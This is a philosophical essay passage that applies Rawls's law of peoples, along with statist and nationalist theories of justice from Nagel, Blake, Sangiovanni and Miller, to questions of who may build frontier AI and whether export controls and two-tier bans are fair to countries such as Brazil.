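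Rawls uses the original position a second time to find principles for relations between peoples. The parties now represent peoples instead of citizens. They do not know how large or strong their people is, what natural resources it has or how far its economy has developed, but they know that conditions in their society are good enough for constitutional democracy. They want to protect their people's independence, security, free institutions and well-being, along with its self-respect, which includes recognition by other peoples as an equal.

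These representatives have much less to decide than the parties in the first original position, who compare whole theories of justice. Rawls gives them a list of principles drawn mostly from existing international law and asks them only how to interpret it. In brief, peoples must:

1. respect one another's freedom and independence;
2. keep their treaties;
3. treat one another as equals, each a party to any agreement that binds it;
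4. not intervene in one another's affairs;
5. go to war only in self-defence;
6. honour human rights;
7. observe limits on how they fight;
8. help peoples whose circumstances keep them from having a just or decent political system.

Rawls says the list is incomplete and expects the representatives to add standards for trade and for common organisations, such as a cooperative bank.

The representatives do not adopt the difference principle, even though they do not know whether their people is rich or poor. A citizen needs income to pursue her own aims in life, and more of it usually helps. A liberal people, in Rawls's view, aims only to remain just, secure and independent. Its representatives already know that it has enough wealth for that, so they have no reason to insist on more.

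Rawls then repeats the procedure for *decent* peoples. These are not liberal democracies, but they respect human rights, do not attack their neighbours and consult their members through the groups they belong to. His imaginary example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country that tolerates other religions. He argues that decent peoples would accept the same eight principles.

### Assistance with a stopping point

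Rawls calls both liberal and decent peoples *well-ordered*. *Burdened societies* are not aggressive, but they lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered. *Outlaw states* refuse to follow the law of peoples, typically because they treat their own advantage as a good enough reason for war. Rawls also counts states as outlaws if they violate the human rights of minorities at home, even if they threaten nobody abroad. The last category is *benevolent absolutisms*, which honour human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

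Under the eighth principle, well-ordered peoples owe burdened societies a *duty of assistance*. The duty is to help a society become able to run its own affairs under just or decent institutions, and it ends once the society can do so, even if the society is still fairly poor. The difference principle has no such cut-off, since it governs the design of an economy for as long as that economy exists.

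The duty of assistance also aims at better institutions, not a larger share of income and wealth. Rawls thinks that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and its people's industriousness, and points out that Japan prospered with few natural resources while Argentina struggled with many. He cites Amartya Sen's study of four famines in which food production had not fallen enough to explain the starvation, and governments had failed to distribute the available food. Assistance often requires money, but Rawls doubts that money alone can repair a bad government.

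Like a humanitarian duty, the duty has an end point, but it requires more than relieving severe need. In the chapter on the law of peoples in his book *Rawls* (2007), Samuel Freeman stresses that burdened societies might need help for a long time with education, infrastructure and technology. He calls this a duty of justice rather than charity, and thinks that a rich people must meet it before dividing income among its own citizens under the difference principle. Menno Kamminga likewise notes that the duty seems to require far more of rich countries than they have done so far. A government that cites Rawls to justify giving less has probably misread him.

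### No claim to an equal share

If Brazil is well-ordered, Rawls's theory gives it no claim to an equal share of the world's compute or of the income from frontier AI. Rawls considers two internally just societies, where the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. A transfer could help the poorer group without making either society unjust. A cosmopolitan would favour the transfer, but Rawls is indifferent to it.

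A burdened society can ask for more. If its government cannot keep land records or pay its teachers on time, and finished AI systems would help, well-ordered peoples may owe it access to those systems and training in their use. They would not owe it a frontier data centre, because a country can have honest courts without one. But the minimum could rise. Rawls defines basic needs by what citizens require to use the rights and opportunities of their own society, so if people come to need AI to use a country's schools and public offices, AI will become a basic need there.

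Rawls defends the cut-off with an example of two countries that start with equal wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. An egalitarian principle without a cut-off would tax the first country to pay the second for as long as the gap lasted, which Rawls finds unacceptable. He reaches the same verdict about two countries with rapid population growth, where growth stops in one as women flourish in politics and business but stays high in the other because of religious values that women hold freely.

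The first example can be recast for AI. Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, each have an income of $30,000 per person. Arden holds down consumption for twenty years to pay for power stations, chips and researchers, and eventually builds frontier AI. Belmar could have done the same, but its voters prefer a shorter working week. Thirty years on, Arden's income is $60,000 per person and Belmar's is still $30,000. By Rawls's reasoning, Belmar has no claim on the difference, because it had the same option and chose something it valued more.

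Suppose that in the fifth year Arden and its allies forbid Belmar to build frontier AI. Incomes might turn out the same as before, but Rawls's argument no longer applies. He stipulates that both peoples are free and able to make their own decisions, and Belmar no longer is. This is true even if Belmar would have turned down frontier AI anyway, just as a man locked in a room is not free to leave even if he would rather stay.

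The obvious remedy is to lift the ban, and Arden does not necessarily owe Belmar half the gap. If there is a good reason to keep the ban, Belmar has a case for compensation. Rawls does not discuss such a case, but he does say that peoples should correct the unjustified distributive effects of their common organisations. A fair amount might be what Belmar would probably have gained by building a frontier system. For a country that could never have afforded one, that amount may be close to zero, even though the ban lowers its standing as much as Belmar's.

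Export controls fall between free choice and a ban. If Belmar may build but nobody will sell it chips, whether it had Arden's option depends on whether it could have obtained them another way.

Critics object to the example even without a ban. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, argues that the distinction between choice and circumstance makes sense only for individuals, but Rawls applies it to whole societies. Tan borrows Beitz's comparison of citizens who suffer from their government's bad policies to children living with their parents' mistakes, rather than adults living with their own. A Belmarian born after the vote on working hours had no part in it, and is in that respect like the fifteen-year-old Brazilian in the luck egalitarians' argument.

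Freeman replies that Rawls's example assumes that every reasonable member of the poorer society freely endorses its policies, so demanding a transfer anyway would imply that people need not bear the consequences of their choices. This reply defends the example as Rawls states it, but it does not apply to Belmarians born later or to members of a decent people like Kazanistan, whose rulers consult them without giving them an equal vote.

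Rawls's defenders could add that each generation can choose again. If young Belmarians want Arden's income, they can vote to work and save more. This answer is reasonable for industries in which latecomers can catch up, but it would be a poor one for frontier AI if the leading systems did much of the work of building their successors, so that a country that started late fell further behind each year. The children's complaint is therefore stronger the longer an early lead lasts.

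Tan also doubts Rawls's view that national wealth depends mainly on domestic causes, because it leaves out trade practices, international law and the consumption of rich countries. Frontier AI supports Tan's objection. Japan could do without its own oil and ore because other countries sold them to it, but thrift and civic virtue will not get a country the most advanced lithography machines if their only maker is forbidden to sell to it.

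### A ban without consent

Under Rawls's third principle, a treaty between the United States and China does not bind Brazil unless Brazil joins. If the two powers enforced it on Brazil anyway, for example by threatening Brazil's suppliers, they would violate the independence that the first principle protects. Rawls thus gives a well-ordered people the stronger form of the development right, which includes a claim against interference.

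Rawls says that the law of peoples itself sets the limits of a people's independence, and that no people may exercise self-determination by subjugating another. A people that endangered all the others by building a dangerous system might also exceed those limits, a question for the later discussion of catastrophe.

Brazil could also consent to a lower tier. Rawls expects peoples to accept some unequal roles in organisations that serve their common ends, where larger peoples contribute more and receive more. Brazil might leave frontier training to a joint project in return for guaranteed access and a vote on how the project runs. Rawls would not object merely because some members build frontier models and others do not.

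But the consent must meet Rawls's *criterion of reciprocity*, which he applies to agreements between peoples as he does to agreements between citizens. Those who propose terms must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free equals, not under pressure from a weaker position. If Brazil signed because its chip supply would otherwise stop, its consent would not meet this test. Plans in which the first signatories press everyone else to join may be open to the same objection, depending on the kind of pressure they use.

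The right of self-defence gives Brazil a further argument. Rawls grants this right to every society that honours human rights and is not aggressive, whether or not it is well-ordered. He cannot mean that it guarantees access to any particular weapon, because he thinks that well-ordered peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves. Yet the right would be worth little if other countries could keep the only effective means of defence to themselves. If protecting a power grid from attack came to require frontier AI, anyone who barred Brazil from building it would have to leave Brazil some other adequate protection, such as defensive systems or a promise of help from allies. Brazil might reasonably doubt a promise that the other side could withdraw during a dispute.

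Export controls need to be judged separately because they leave the liberty to build intact. Rawls thinks peoples would agree to keep trade free and competitive, because none of their representatives knows whether their own people's economy is large or small. He assumes that the richer nations will not try to monopolise markets or form cartels. Trade in advanced chips does not fit that assumption, since there are few suppliers and the United States can veto some foreign sales. A representative who did not know whether she spoke for the United States or Brazil would be unlikely to agree that whoever controls a bottleneck may decide who else can buy. She might well accept a narrower rule that allowed peoples to withhold chips from outlaw states.

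### When a monopoly damages relations between peoples

Rawls denies that inequality between peoples is unjust in itself, but he says it is unjust when it has unjust effects on relations among peoples or on the institutions they share. He gives three reasons for worrying about inequality inside a country and asks how far each applies between peoples. These reasons make a useful test for a monopoly on frontier AI, whether one state or a small bloc holds it.

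One reason is that the poor suffer hardship. Between peoples, the duty of assistance already addresses this, and access to finished AI systems could be part of that assistance.

Another reason to object to inequality is that people treat those with much less as inferiors. Rawls thinks that citizens of a poorer well-ordered country have no good reason to feel inferior, because each people decides for itself how much wealth matters to it. If it is dissatisfied, it can save more or borrow. This answer works fairly well for a country that has fallen behind in AI and is free to catch up, but it fails completely for an excluded state. Brazil could not leave the lower tier by saving or borrowing, and Brazilians who felt that others ranked them as inferiors would be right, because the treaty itself would rank them lower.

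The remaining reason is that great inequality makes political processes unfair, as when the rich can buy influence over elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a large gap between peoples could have a similar effect, either by keeping the weaker side from negotiating treaties as an equal or by tempting the stronger side to intervene in the weaker side's affairs. If Brazil's tax office, hospitals and banks all ran on systems from two American companies, both delegations in farm tariff talks with the United States would know that Washington could order the companies to suspend their service. Brazil might then give way even if no one made a threat.

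A Rawlsian can reply that well-ordered peoples would not use such power, because they are satisfied with what they have and take no pleasure in ruling others. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that, on Rawls's assumptions, inequality alone is unlikely to cause problems among them. But Rawls admits that actual democracies have oligarchic tendencies and monopolistic interests, and that they have intervened in weaker countries, often covertly. His reassurance applies to peoples who fit his definition, whereas Brazil has to deal with the actual United States and China. Philosophers who object to domination would add that the power to cut Brazil off is a wrong even if nobody uses it.

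The damage a monopoly would do depends on what alternatives other states have. If Brazil can switch between rival suppliers, or run its own system that is only a few months behind, the leading states have little power over it. If one bloc controls every adequate system and its lead keeps growing, that bloc could have great power over states like Brazil. Even then, Rawls's theory would not require equal shares, because the injustice lies in how the gap affects relations between peoples. Contracts that a supplier could not break for political reasons, with a neutral body to judge disputes, might be enough.

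### Nuclear weapons and outlaw states

In a short remark on nuclear weapons, Rawls seems to accept something like a two-tier regime. He thinks liberal and decent peoples could ban these weapons among themselves fairly easily, since they have no reason to fight one another. But he thinks some must remain as long as there are outlaw states, to deter those states and to make sure they do not obtain nuclear weapons and use them against well-ordered peoples. He leaves it to experts to decide how best to do this.

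By analogy with nuclear weapons, well-ordered peoples could build frontier AI and deny it to outlaw states. The analogy does not support banning only some well-ordered peoples from building it, because Rawls would prefer that all well-ordered peoples give up their nuclear weapons. He does not say which of them should keep the weapons that remain. If only a few did, they would hold them to protect everyone, and the others would have good reason to ask for a say in their use.

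A state outside an alliance is not an outlaw unless its conduct makes it one. The middle tier of the American AI Diffusion Rule included Switzerland, Poland and Brazil, and nobody could seriously call them outlaws. Rawls would not support a club of democracies that barred Kazanistan from building frontier AI, since Kazanistan respects human rights and threatens no one. But if the generals in the earlier example persecute their critics, they run an outlaw state, and Rawls would agree with the cosmopolitans that others may keep them from building frontier AI.

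Rawls also limits how well-ordered peoples may treat outlaw states. He wants them to form their policy in a common forum, which is hard to reconcile with a list drawn up by one government. Their long-term aim is to bring outlaw states into the society of peoples, so a ban should end when the state's conduct changes. He holds leaders, not civilians, responsible for an outlaw state's wars, which is a further reason to give the generals' subjects access to medical AI. This question hardly arises for nuclear weapons because they have no medical use.

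Supporters of a wider ban might say that an outlaw state could steal a frontier model from a well-ordered people with poor security. This fairly extends Rawls's worry about outlaw states obtaining nuclear weapons, but it justifies a security standard for every developer, including American companies, and perhaps help for those who cannot meet it. A rule that Brazil may never build a frontier model, however good its security, would go well beyond that. Rawls's remark is about hostile states, so the danger that a careful, well-meaning developer loses control of its own system is a separate matter.

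### Whether the world has a basic structure

Some critics accept Rawls's procedure but deny that it leads to his principles. In *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Buchanan (2000) thinks that representatives of peoples could plausibly choose principles for relations between states, but argues that they would choose quite different ones if Rawls had taken account of the *global* basic structure, the worldwide institutions that are an important subject of justice. In his subtitle, he calls Rawls's principles rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", the old order of separate sovereign states. The chip trade illustrates the objection. A representative who knew that foreign export rules could decide whether her people's industries succeed would want a principle governing those rules, and perhaps one governing how the gains are distributed.

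Freeman replies to such critics that the difference principle is a guide for legislators who design property law, contracts, company law and taxes together, and that there is no world legislature to do this. If each government designed its own laws to benefit the world's poorest people, it would still have no control over the laws those people live under. If governments applied the principle only to international trade, they would leave out most of the world's wealth. When Freeman wrote, the United States exported about 11 percent of its product. Freeman considers global institutions secondary because they rest on treaties between peoples that already have their own basic structures.

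Freeman still thinks Rawls could have supported a temporary global principle of distribution to repair past exploitation. He also thinks that global economic institutions, if they became extensive enough, might warrant a permanent but partial principle, which could redistribute some of the proceeds of international trade. An agency that licensed training runs, inspected data centres and decided which countries could import chips would be a step toward such institutions. Governments that created this agency to enforce a two-tier regime would strengthen the case for sharing the regime's gains.

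Tan objects instead that the duty of assistance takes existing ownership for granted. If the United States helps a burdened society out of its own property, it can attach conditions, such as a promise to copy American export controls, but it has far less right to do so if part of that property justly belonged to the other society all along. Whether the aid is generous therefore depends on who rightly owns what. Freeman's point that assistance is a duty of justice does not fully answer this, since a person can have a strict duty to give away something that is rightfully hers. He has a better answer in Rawls's treatment of trade. Rawls tests trade rules by what representatives would accept without knowing whether their people is rich or poor, so he does not take the existing rules as given. The test covers the terms on which peoples exchange chips, but probably not the wealth a country built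 up under earlier, less fair terms.

### Whether peoples are the right parties

These disputes rest on a disagreement about whose interests count. Beitz (2000), in an essay also titled *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, sees the main difference between Rawls and cosmopolitan theories in Rawls's tendency to treat societies as moral agents, with interests of their own and a capacity to bear responsibility over time. In the recast example, Arden decides to invest in AI and Belmar declines. In practice, the directors of a few companies make many of these decisions, and a people's economy may depend on frontier AI even though the people never voted on it. This makes it less clear that the people as a whole has earned the gains or should bear the losses.

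Freeman replies that Rawls cares about peoples because he cares about individuals. People become free and equal citizens only in a society with shared institutions, and their votes matter only if that society can decide its own future. If foreign governments decide Brazil's technological future, each Brazilian's vote is worth less. This gives individuals a good reason to object to a ban, and a cosmopolitan could accept much of the argument.

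That reason is weaker in Kazanistan, where people do not have equal votes. Rawls gives such peoples equal standing out of mutual respect, and he expects that refusing it would lead to contempt among liberal peoples and bitterness among the peoples refused. Tan answers that liberals should tolerate different religions and philosophies but need not treat an illiberal political system as equally acceptable. He also points out that decent peoples could accept an egalitarian principle between countries while rejecting liberal politics at home, so respect for them is no reason to leave global inequality alone. Kazanistan's government might gladly accept an equal share of the world's compute, but its dissidents might not welcome it, and Rawls can offer them only basic human rights and a hearing, which fall short of the full liberties of citizens in a democracy.

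## Statist and nationalist views: equality is owed among fellow citizens

Rawls confines the difference principle to a single society, but he says fairly little about what makes a state so different from the rest of the world. Some statists explain the difference by the way a state uses force, others by what citizens do for one another, and nationalists by belonging to a nation. If any of them is right, the United States could keep the gains from frontier AI for Americans without being unjust to Brazilians, though it would still owe Brazilians something.

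### Laws in the citizens' own name

The best-known statist argument comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (2015), in *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish edition of an article from 2005. Nagel starts from Hobbes, who thought that justice is possible only under a sovereign. Fair institutions work only if a great many people keep to the rules, and nobody can count on the others unless some authority makes the rules and enforces them. Nagel thinks this is true even of people who care about fairness for its own sake. Once a state exists, its members owe one another more than before:

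1. A state forces its members to obey its laws, and most of them never chose to belong to it.
2. It also makes those laws in their name and expects them to accept its authority when they disagree.
3. Members therefore share responsibility for the inequalities that the laws produce, and have, in the words of the English original, "standing to ask why we should accept them" (quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of class notes).
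4. Outsiders do not have this double role, so the state does not owe them the same answer.

Immigration law illustrates the fourth step. A Brazilian turned away at the American border may suffer badly from the rule that excludes her. The United States enforces that rule against her, but not in her name. For Nagel, it is enough that the rule does not violate her human rights.

Nagel concedes to the luck egalitarians that nobody deserves to be born in a particular country, so an arbitrary fact decides who may object to arbitrary inequalities. He finds this surprising but not inconsistent, because he thinks unchosen inequality is unjust when people must take part in the system that produces it, but not in itself. He says the choice between the two views is difficult, and that his own is probably correct.

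The class at Pomona College raised the case of people ruled by a monarch or a dictator. They have little responsibility for the laws, so their claim to equality would seem to be weaker than that of citizens in a democracy, which is perverse. Nagel answers a similar question about colonies and military occupations in a footnote. He says that a colonial government claims authority and does not rule by force alone. It expects its subjects to support a legal system that supposedly serves their interests, and in that broad sense it governs in their name. On this reasoning, the subjects of dictators keep their claim to equality, but it is less clear who counts as an outsider, since a body that claimed authority over the whole world's AI development might govern in everyone's name too.

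### Coercion and autonomy

Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that a liberal can care impartially about everyone in the world and still care about relative shares only among people who live under the same state's coercion. His argument does not require the idea that citizens author their laws.

*Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* (Sangiovanni 2016), a reply to Blake's later book *Justice and Foreign Policy*, sets out Blake's reasoning. People are autonomous when they are mentally able to choose, have enough options, and are free from domination by others. Everyone in the world has a claim to the minimum conditions for such a life. Fellow citizens have a further claim because the law constantly coerces them. It threatens thieves with prison, and it also determines what counts as theft, which contracts are valid and how much tax people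 pay on their salaries. Coercion infringes autonomy, so the state must justify the whole legal system to each person under it. Blake thinks the worst-off could accept that system only if it satisfied something like the difference principle.

Sangiovanni objects that the duty of equality survives when the coercion stops. He imagines a just state in which a terrorist attack disables the police and army for several years. Out of solidarity, most people keep paying their taxes and obeying the courts. A few rich citizens then announce that they no longer owe the high taxes that kept shares equal, because nobody is coercing them. Their claim seems plainly wrong. Blake answers that a hidden threat remains, since people who disobeyed could lose the protection of the law. Sangiovanni then changes the example so that nothing happens to those who stop paying, and the rich citizens' argument still seems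 wrong.

He also doubts that coercion can explain why only the coerced have a claim. Suppose I threaten to break your arm unless you hand over your car, which I need to save ten people from drowning. I owe you a justification, but my justification is that the threat would save the ten, whom nobody has threatened. Similarly, the United States may owe Americans a special justification for its tax laws, but the interests of poor people in Brazil could be part of that justification.

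In *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, Caney points out that even if Blake were right about coercion, he would have shown only that one argument for equality does not extend beyond the border. A cosmopolitan could still rely on a different one, such as the argument from the luck of birth.

### Reciprocity among those who keep a state going

According to Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Sangiovanni holds that people owe egalitarian obligations only to others in their state, and that these obligations come from reciprocity. In a 2007 article, he argues that citizens and residents provide one another with basic collective goods, chiefly protection from attack and a stable system of property, by paying taxes and obeying the law. An engineer in San Francisco could not turn her talent into a fortune without those goods, so she owes a fair return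 to the people who maintain them. She does not owe the same to people in Brazil, because they do not maintain American courts and police.

This explains the example of the disabled police force, because the citizens there are still maintaining their state. It also allows for some justice across borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sangiovanni thinks that if the global system comes to produce public goods of its own, people have claims to a fair share of those goods, but not of everything else.

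A two-tier regime might well create such a claim. If Brazil and a hundred other states agreed not to build frontier AI, and this made a disaster less likely, they would be helping to produce safety for everyone, including the states that kept building. By Sangiovanni's reasoning, the builders would owe them a fair return for that restraint. The builders might have to give the excluded states reliable protection and a part in running the regime, but would not have to make Brazil as rich as the United States.

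### Nationality

The British political theorist David Miller starts from nations rather than states. He defines a nation as a community whose members share an identity, a public culture and a homeland, and want to govern themselves. He holds that national ties are valuable in themselves and create special duties, much as friendship does.

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller argues that there is no neutral way to measure equality between nations. If one village has a football pitch and another has a tennis court, we can say that their sports facilities are roughly equal. If one has a school and the other has a church, the comparison depends on what people value, and nations value different things. The same difficulty arises with AI, since an equal number of chips per person would mean little to a country that wants medical systems in its own languages and has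 no wish to train a frontier model.

Like Rawls with his two countries, Miller argues that equality between self-governing nations could last only if someone kept correcting the results of their choices. He still recognises duties of global justice. Nations must respect everyone's basic human rights, must not exploit vulnerable people or communities, and must leave every political community the opportunity to govern itself and pursue social justice at home.

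The four views apply differently to the gifted Brazilian engineer once she has a visa and works in California. American law coerces her, so by Blake's reasoning the United States owes her equality with other residents. Sangiovanni would agree, because her taxes help pay for the courts. Nagel says the higher standard applies to anyone who joins a society, which presumably includes her if she settles. For Miller, her claim would probably depend on whether she is becoming part of the American nation or only working there for a few years. If she goes home, none of the four gives her a claim to an equal share of what the United States gains from AI.

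### What a leading state owes outsiders

Suppose an American company builds a system that does most of an accountant's work and earns $200 billion a year from it. Accountants in Ohio who lose their jobs can demand that the United States justify the tax and property laws that let the company keep so much. If those laws must satisfy the difference principle, statism can be quite demanding at home. An accountant in São Paulo who loses her job to the same system cannot demand this of the United States, even though she has lost just as much.

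Nagel similarly contrasts two people he trades with, a coffee grower in Brazil and a worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer, with a Californian who picks his lettuce and lives under the same national government as he does. He doubts that trade gives the first two even a weaker version of the Californian's claim. A contract between two Americans is part of a system of tax and property law that must be fair as a whole. A trade agreement between states has no such system behind it, so nothing guarantees a just outcome, and Nagel does not think justice requires one.

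The leading state still has duties, some of them heavy. Nagel cites estimates that nearly 20 percent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 percent in high-income economies averaged 75 dollars. He considers this a humanitarian disaster whatever one thinks about justice. If a frontier system could help stop an epidemic in a poor country, the state that has the system must help if it can do so without seriously sacrificing its own ends. Because this duty is humanitarian, it would end when the epidemic ended.

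Nagel adds that bargaining between states should be humane. He thinks rich countries can best achieve this by letting poor ones sell what their cheap labour produces, and he calls it indecent to shut out their crops by subsidising farmers at home. Frontier AI could weaken this approach. If it does clerical and call-centre work for less than a worker in Manila earns, open markets will not help the Philippines much, and rich countries will have to rely more on direct aid.

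The only other duties to outsiders that Nagel recognises are to respect human rights and not to support unjust governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia places him at the extreme end of these views for that reason, and places Blake on the moderate side. Blake thinks states should help others secure the minimum conditions of autonomy, should support the growth of democracy abroad and must not undermine it. An American company that sold the generals in the earlier example a system for finding their critics would violate the duty not to undermine democracy, and Nagel would call the sale complicity in injustice.

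Miller's rule against exploitation applies to the terms on which a leading state offers access to its AI. A state would break the rule if it demanded the medical records of a whole population in return for the only system that can diagnose a spreading disease. Making a profit would not by itself be exploitation, nor would selling Brazil last year's model while Americans use the new one.

### Refusing to share and forbidding

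The claim that the United States need not share its capacity to build frontier AI does not imply that it may keep other countries from acquiring that capacity. In Hohfeld's terms, the statist arguments imply that Brazil has no claim to assistance, but they leave open whether it has a claim against interference.

Statist premises give Brazil a reason to object to a ban. If citizens owe one another equality through their own institutions, Brazil's government owes equality to Brazilians and may need technology and income to provide it. A foreign ban on building frontier AI would then interfere with the duties statists regard as the most demanding. Nagel says we owe other people, as individuals, the freedom to help themselves collectively and, to some extent, the means to do so. Miller's duty to leave every community the opportunity for self-government supports the same objection.

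Nagel derives this respect from the human rights of a country's members, not from the equality of peoples. He therefore disagrees with Rawls about Kazanistan, the decent but undemocratic people. He thinks liberal states have no duty to tolerate its political system and no duty to change it. Kazanistan's rulers could complain about a ban only on behalf of the people it would hurt.

A supporter of the ban might compare it to an immigration rule, which the United States also enforces against outsiders without acting in their name. If the comparison holds, the ban would only have to respect outsiders' human rights, and the freedom to train a very large AI model is not obviously a human right. But an immigration rule decides who may enter American territory, while the ban would decide what Brazilians may do in Brazil. Nagel says that states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm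 others. The best statist case for a ban would therefore be that Brazil's system would endanger people elsewhere, and it would not matter that Americans built theirs first.

Export controls are harder to classify, but Blake's account of threats and offers helps. As Sangiovanni explains it, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the other side worse off than it morally ought to be. If a state refuses to keep trading with a poorer one unless its forces can use the poorer state's military bases, it coerces the poorer state only if it already had a duty to trade. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a larger chip allowance to governments that aligned their export controls with American ones. If the United States owed those governments no chips, the offer was merely a hard bargain.

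The result may be different when the United States threatens a Taiwanese factory that wants to sell to a Brazilian buyer. Brazil cannot claim that Taiwan must sell to it, but it may well have a claim that third parties must not stop a willing seller. American officials could answer that the factory uses American tools, and that they are only setting conditions on their own property. This answer is plausible for conditions the factory accepted when it bought the tools, but less so for conditions that the United States adds later and backs by threatening to ruin the factory.

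Sangiovanni thinks this test undermines Blake's argument for equality among citizens. If people are coerced only when they end up worse off than they ought to be, a perfectly just tax law coerces nobody, so coercion could not be why a just state owes its citizens equality. A statist who wants to use the test abroad may therefore need another argument for equality at home, such as Sangiovanni's own or Miller's.

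### Falling behind by choice or by force

Miller distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Outcome responsibility* concerns who should receive the gains and bear the losses from an action, whether or not anyone is to blame. *Remedial responsibility* is the duty to put a bad situation right, and it can fall on whoever caused the harm, benefited from it or is best able to help. He thinks nations can have both kinds because their members take part in common practices and share the benefits.

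Belmar's voters preferred a shorter working week to power stations and chips, so the country has outcome responsibility for its lack of frontier AI. It cannot ask richer countries to make up the difference, although they would have to help if its people fell into severe need.

Imagine a third country, Corvia, that spent twenty years building power stations and training engineers before a foreign government cut off its supply of chips. Corvia is now fifteen years behind the frontier. Suppose that neglecting its universities would have put it five years behind anyway. By Miller's reasoning, Corvia should bear responsibility for those five years, and the foreign government may have to answer for the other ten. Whether it does depends on whether it only refused to sell its own chips, which it was free to do, or also wrongly blocked other sellers. If it did wrong Corvia, it should undo the damage,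 which could mean providing chips, money or guaranteed access, but it need not make the two countries equal.

In practice, nobody could divide the delay so precisely. A government that expects others to cut off its supply may never start to build, and an observer would then mistake its caution for lack of interest. Most countries outside the frontier also differ from both Belmar and Corvia because they were too poor to have had a serious choice. Outcome responsibility does not explain why their people should bear the loss. Miller would give them enough help to reach a minimum and an opportunity to govern themselves, while a luck egalitarian would object to any inequality that remained.

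Miller also thinks people are more responsible for national decisions the more open and democratic their country is. The generals' subjects can hardly be held responsible for the money spent on palaces. Young Belmarians had no part in the vote on working hours, but Miller argues that they share responsibility for it through national inheritance. In his view, people who take pride in their nation's achievements and live on what it built cannot disown its mistakes. This argument is stronger for an old and successful country than for a poor one, because children in a poor country inherit mostly its mistakes.

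### Whether the leaders own what they keep

Critics say that these views let rich states justify keeping their advantages. They argue that a state could acquire most of the world's compute, claim that it owes equality only to its own citizens, and then divide the proceeds among people who were already rich. Nagel admits that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but says that this does not make it false.

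Caney makes a stronger form of the objection, that statists say who should share and by what principle, but not what there is to share. If a government has borrowed money, it must subtract the debt before dividing its wealth among its citizens. It must also subtract whatever it owes to needy foreigners, future generations and the victims of past injustice, and perhaps part of the natural resources in its territory. Working out how much is left requires a general theory of who owns what, and global egalitarians offer one. Tan (2006) likewise asks about the justice of the boundaries themselves in his title, *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*.

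Statists can accept much of this. Nagel holds that citizens must help compensate for harm their society has done, even if they did none of it themselves. On Miller's view, a nation inherits debts as well as benefits, so a country that inherits a chip industry also inherits responsibility for any theft or conquest that helped to pay for it. If an American company trained its systems on Brazilian writers' work without the right to, the writers would have a claim to payment. None of this requires equality between countries. Caney's point does not show that equality is required either, since the general theory might let states keep whatever they produced without wronging anyone.

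But statists do need such a theory, and they cannot get it from their account of citizenship. Blake partly avoids the problem by taking the unequal wealth of states as given, since he thinks it is unlikely to change soon. Caney replies, as Beitz and Pogge would, that the inequality is not permissible just because states are unwilling to reduce it. He seems right. Anyone who defends American control of compute has to show that Americans acquired it fairly, and the statist arguments about what citizens owe one another do not help with that.

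### Avoiding justice by staying apart

A further objection is that a state could escape duties of justice by refusing to create shared institutions. The United States might choose export controls over an international AI agency because an agency would expose it to demands for equal treatment. Nagel accepts that a state may do this. He compares it to declining to marry or have children, which create special obligations but which nobody has a duty to do. He observes that rich countries already want more effective global institutions without the wider responsibilities that would come with them.

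The comparison with marriage works for a state that keeps to itself, but not so well for one that goes on controlling others while declining any formal tie. An employer who sets a driver's hours, routes and pay does not escape an employer's duties by calling him a contractor. Nagel's argument also has the uncomfortable result that Washington would owe Brazilians less of an explanation if it simply threatened their suppliers than if an agency asked them to obey its limits on AI as legitimate law. They could ask the agency why the limits were unequal, but the threats would not ask them to accept anything. Whether such pressure itself creates duties of justice is a question for views that find coercion between states as well as within them.

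Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, argues that shared institutions may be needed to carry out justice without being needed for people to have claims to it. If so, the lack of institutions is a reason to build them. Nagel would answer that the claim to equality does not exist before the institutions do, so nobody has a duty to build them for the sake of equality.

Nagel can partly answer the objection, because the duties to relieve severe need and to respect human rights do not depend on shared institutions. He also says that states cannot fulfil the duty of rescue on a large scale without international bodies. He follows Hobbes and Kant in thinking that people must form a state with whoever is nearby when they need one for peace and basic security. If frontier AI let every country threaten every other, a similar argument might require a common authority over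 it, and the leading states could no longer refuse one merely to avoid its burdens. The other statists are less vulnerable to the objection. Miller's duties to other nations do not depend on shared institutions, and Sangiovanni can say that a state which benefits from others' restraint already owes them something in return, even if it has signed no agreement.

Nagel doubts that a just global order will begin with a fair agreement. He expects that powerful states will create unjust institutions that serve their interests, and that the people living under those institutions will later demand a say in them, as happened inside many states. A two-tier regime for AI could begin that way. Brazilians would have to live under it in the meantime, and their demands might fail, especially if the states in charge had the only frontier systems.

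## Views that tie duties to coercion, trade or dependence between states

Some philosophers hold that our duties to outsiders depend on what we do to them or with them, such as writing rules they cannot escape, stopping them at a border, trading with them or keeping the power to cut them off. These philosophers reject both the cosmopolitans' single global standard and the sharp line that statists draw at national borders. They think any of these relationships may create duties that go beyond relieving severe need but do not require equal shares. A ban on building frontier AI is a good test of these views because the states that enforce it do something to the excluded states, rather than merely keeping something for themselves.

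### Rules that a country cannot afford to refuse

Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("Is there no justice outside the state?"), object that Nagel leaves too little room for duties that go beyond humanitarian aid but fall short of full equality. One of their examples is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets common trade rules and settles disputes about them. Membership is formally voluntary, and a government can leave on six months' notice, but hardly any could realistically do so because nearly all of their trading partners are members. A government that stays cannot ignore the rules it dislikes.

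Nagel regards international organisations as bargains between states that pursue their own interests. Cohen and Sabel reply that when leaving an organisation is not a real option, people have to live by the rules it makes. They argue that its members then owe those people a justification for the rules, a hearing and some consideration of their interests, even though there is no world state.

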